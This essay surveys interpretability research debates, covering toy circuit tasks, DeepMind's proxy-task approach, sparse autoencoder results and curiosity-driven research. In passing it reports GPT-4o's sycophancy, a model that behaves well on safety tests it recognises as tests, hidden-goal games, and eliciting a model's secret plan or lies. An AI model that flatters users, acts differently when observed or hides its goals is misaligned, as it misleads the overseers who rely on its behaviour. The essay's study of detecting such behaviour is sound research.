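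Potts (2025), an interpretability enthusiast, shares the concern. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, he asks colleagues to study problems that matter instead of illustrating their methods on toy problems and hoping that someone else will apply them. His example is the extreme sycophancy in OpenAI's GPT-4o. People noticed it from the model's behaviour, traced its causes by informal analysis, and fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody found or used a circuit. Potts says that if interpretability had played a meaningful part, he would have been convinced of its value for safety. But he also wants more deep theory, and notes that number theory seemed practically irrelevant until modern encryption.

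### Replacing toy tasks with tests tied to a goal

In December 2025, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now judges its work by what it calls proxy tasks, which are objective tests on current models that track progress towards a goal for future ones. The hidden-goal games are one example.

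The team tries the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and develops new ones only when those fail. It would also judge reverse-engineering by its results on tasks. It doesn't recommend toy models or GPT-2 small for open-ended exploration, because they differ so much from current systems that researchers may only be studying quirks of those models. It would still support such a project if the link to a real goal were convincing.

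Much of the team's evidence comes from its own work on sparse autoencoders, which took up much of 2024. The researchers had measured progress by how accurately an autoencoder could reconstruct a model's activations with few active features. These scores improved, but nobody knew what a smaller error was worth. The team learned more by trying to use the features:

- Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) tried to detect harmful intent in prompts unlike those used for training. Sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained directly on the activations.
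- Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, found several uses that looked promising, then matched the results with simple methods. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes this as a repeated pattern, in which the advantage disappeared whenever the researchers looked hard for a strong baseline.
- Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in a set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Anthropic researchers subtracted a vector that represented this awareness, and the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not beat it.

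The first two studies share authors, including Nanda, so they are not fully independent. But MIB, by a different team led by Mueller, reached a similar conclusion using more traditional tasks. It found that features from sparse autoencoders were no better than a model's ordinary neurons for locating known concepts inside the model. A benchmark built partly on familiar tasks could therefore detect the same weakness.

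None of this evidence is about circuit discovery, but faithfulness could be misleading circuit researchers just as reconstruction error misled the DeepMind team. A slightly lower CMD on IOI is an improvement, but it doesn't show what researchers can now do that they couldn't before. *CircuitKIT* (Seth et al., 2026) notes that a circuit's scores may not match its performance in applications. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al.) proposes judging interpretability by whether it leads to concrete decisions outside the field.

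How researchers judge a method also depends on which proxy task they choose. In *Position*, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that sparse autoencoders are weak at acting on known concepts but good at discovering unknown ones. Nanda's team largely agrees. This defence applies less to circuit discovery, because circuit discovery starts from a behaviour someone has already identified, and simple methods are strongest when researchers know what they are looking for.

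### Whether proxy tasks have the same faults

A proxy task can reward the wrong thing as easily as a toy task can. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", which would do very well on a test full of such admissions but fail on a careful liar. The team also criticises the best-known hidden-goal game because the investigators received a dataset that included the suspicious training documents, so some solutions were little more than a clever text search. It recommends regularly attacking one's own proxy tasks, but it gives no general way to tell when a task no longer measures progress towards the goal. Proxy tasks are usually more clearly relevant than known circuits, which have fairly reliable answer keys but doubtful relevance. However, a high score on a proxy task may come from a shortcut.

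A reader commenting on the post defended artificial test models on the grounds that future systems will differ greatly from today's. For example, researchers can sometimes extract a secret from a model by starting its answer for it, with words such as "My secret plan is". This works now, but smarter models may learn to recognise the trick. A model trained to recognise it would therefore be a better test than any ordinary current model, the reader argued. DeepMind's side replied that such models are useful for testing one specific prediction but not for exploring freely. By that standard, a semi-synthetic model is a reasonable way to test whether a method can handle backup heads, but a poor way to discover unexpected facts about language models.

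Other critics worry that researchers will learn less about how models work. Yogesh argues in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* that researchers who work with a model's internals take on extra burdens and then have to compete with simpler methods that lack them, so only work that beats those methods survives, whether or not it taught anyone how the model works. Another reader of the DeepMind post pointed out that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, least of all within ten years.

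*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) makes the same case with the history of glass. In 1600, glassmakers in Murano, near Venice, sold spectacles, which were extremely useful. Galileo used the glass to make a telescope, impressed the Venetian Senate by showing it distant ships, then pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was no practical problem to solve. A reader objected that this was not idle curiosity, because Galileo had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves, and Bau revised the text to say so.

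That correction matters for toy tasks because it makes Galileo an example of curiosity guided by a large question. Studying how networks store more concepts than they have dimensions fits that description better than making the list of IOI heads slightly more complete. Newton, Darwin and Galileo are famous because they succeeded. To judge curiosity as a research strategy, one would also have to count the people who followed their curiosity and found nothing.

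Nanda's team agrees that some researchers should do curiosity-driven work, though its members disagree about how many. The team also accepts a correct prediction as a proxy task if it is about a model's behaviour and not just about other interpretability measurements. Work on toy models can meet this condition. For example, Gao and colleagues correctly predicted a small model's mistakes with nested brackets.

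### Broadening the benchmarks instead

Mueller and colleagues write that a benchmark is a claim about what a field should consider important. They kept IOI and arithmetic but added less-studied tasks, to guard against improvements that hold only for familiar ones. The science questions revealed differences between methods that do not appear on IOI.

But adding a task doesn't make people work on it. In the 2025 competition that Arad and colleagues describe, the science questions were optional, and no team submitted circuits for them in Llama. Even the new tasks had to be convenient in some ways, with one-token answers, matched counterfactuals and models that usually answer correctly. The organisers could change the incentives by making the science questions compulsory, or by giving no credit for further gains on tasks where several methods are already almost perfect.

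Gao describes a related problem with measures. The strictest tests of a circuit give every existing method a score of zero. A paper that uses a slightly stricter test than earlier papers will therefore report results that look no more impressive, so few people want to write one. Harder tasks have the same disadvantage for authors, so reviewers and funders would have to deliberately reward work on them.

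### What would change people's minds

Some of these disagreements are about facts that further research could settle:

| Disputed claim | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Results on known circuits predict results on larger models | Methods keep roughly the same order across many known-circuit models and many trained ones, on the same measure | The order changes even when the measure and the prompts stay the same |
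| Circuits can solve practical problems | A circuit helps to find or fix a fault that prompting, linear probes and reading the model's reasoning had missed | Simple methods do as well whenever researchers tune them with equal care |
| Understanding small models leads to understanding large ones | Explaining ARC's models becomes routine, and the same techniques work at the next size up | The same models still resist explanation after several more years of serious work |

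One clear success on the second claim would probably persuade Potts and might persuade Nanda's team, which says it would welcome a complex method that verifiably works. It is harder to say what would persuade people to stop pursuing complete understanding, because they can always reply that the work needs more time.

Researchers also disagree about how much time remains before powerful AI arrives. Nanda's team wants its work to be useful within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that human-level AI arrives in two to five years. The team adds that frequent feedback would be valuable even if twenty years remained. One supporter of Gao's position calls a research programme promising if it could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. If AI systems can do much of that work, short timelines are a weaker argument against ambitious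 projects. Results on IOI and InterpBench are not evidence about how soon powerful AI will arrive, so two people who agree about every experiment in the table could still fund different projects.

They may also have different goals. Bau hopes to learn what thinking is and would value the answer even if it had no application. Nanda's team wants advanced AI to go well and treats understanding as one means among several. People who share that goal still disagree about how to achieve it. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* contrasts ambitious interpretability work, which might one day guarantee that an AI reports its beliefs honestly, with pragmatic work, which may only strengthen existing safety strategies.

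It is easy to justify testing a new discovery method on the models from Gupta and colleagues, who trained most of them in one to eight hours on a single GPU and released them publicly. The test takes little compute and may reveal a mistake. A project whose main result would be a better score on IOI is much harder to justify, because there is little room left for improvement and a further gain would not settle any of the claims in the table.
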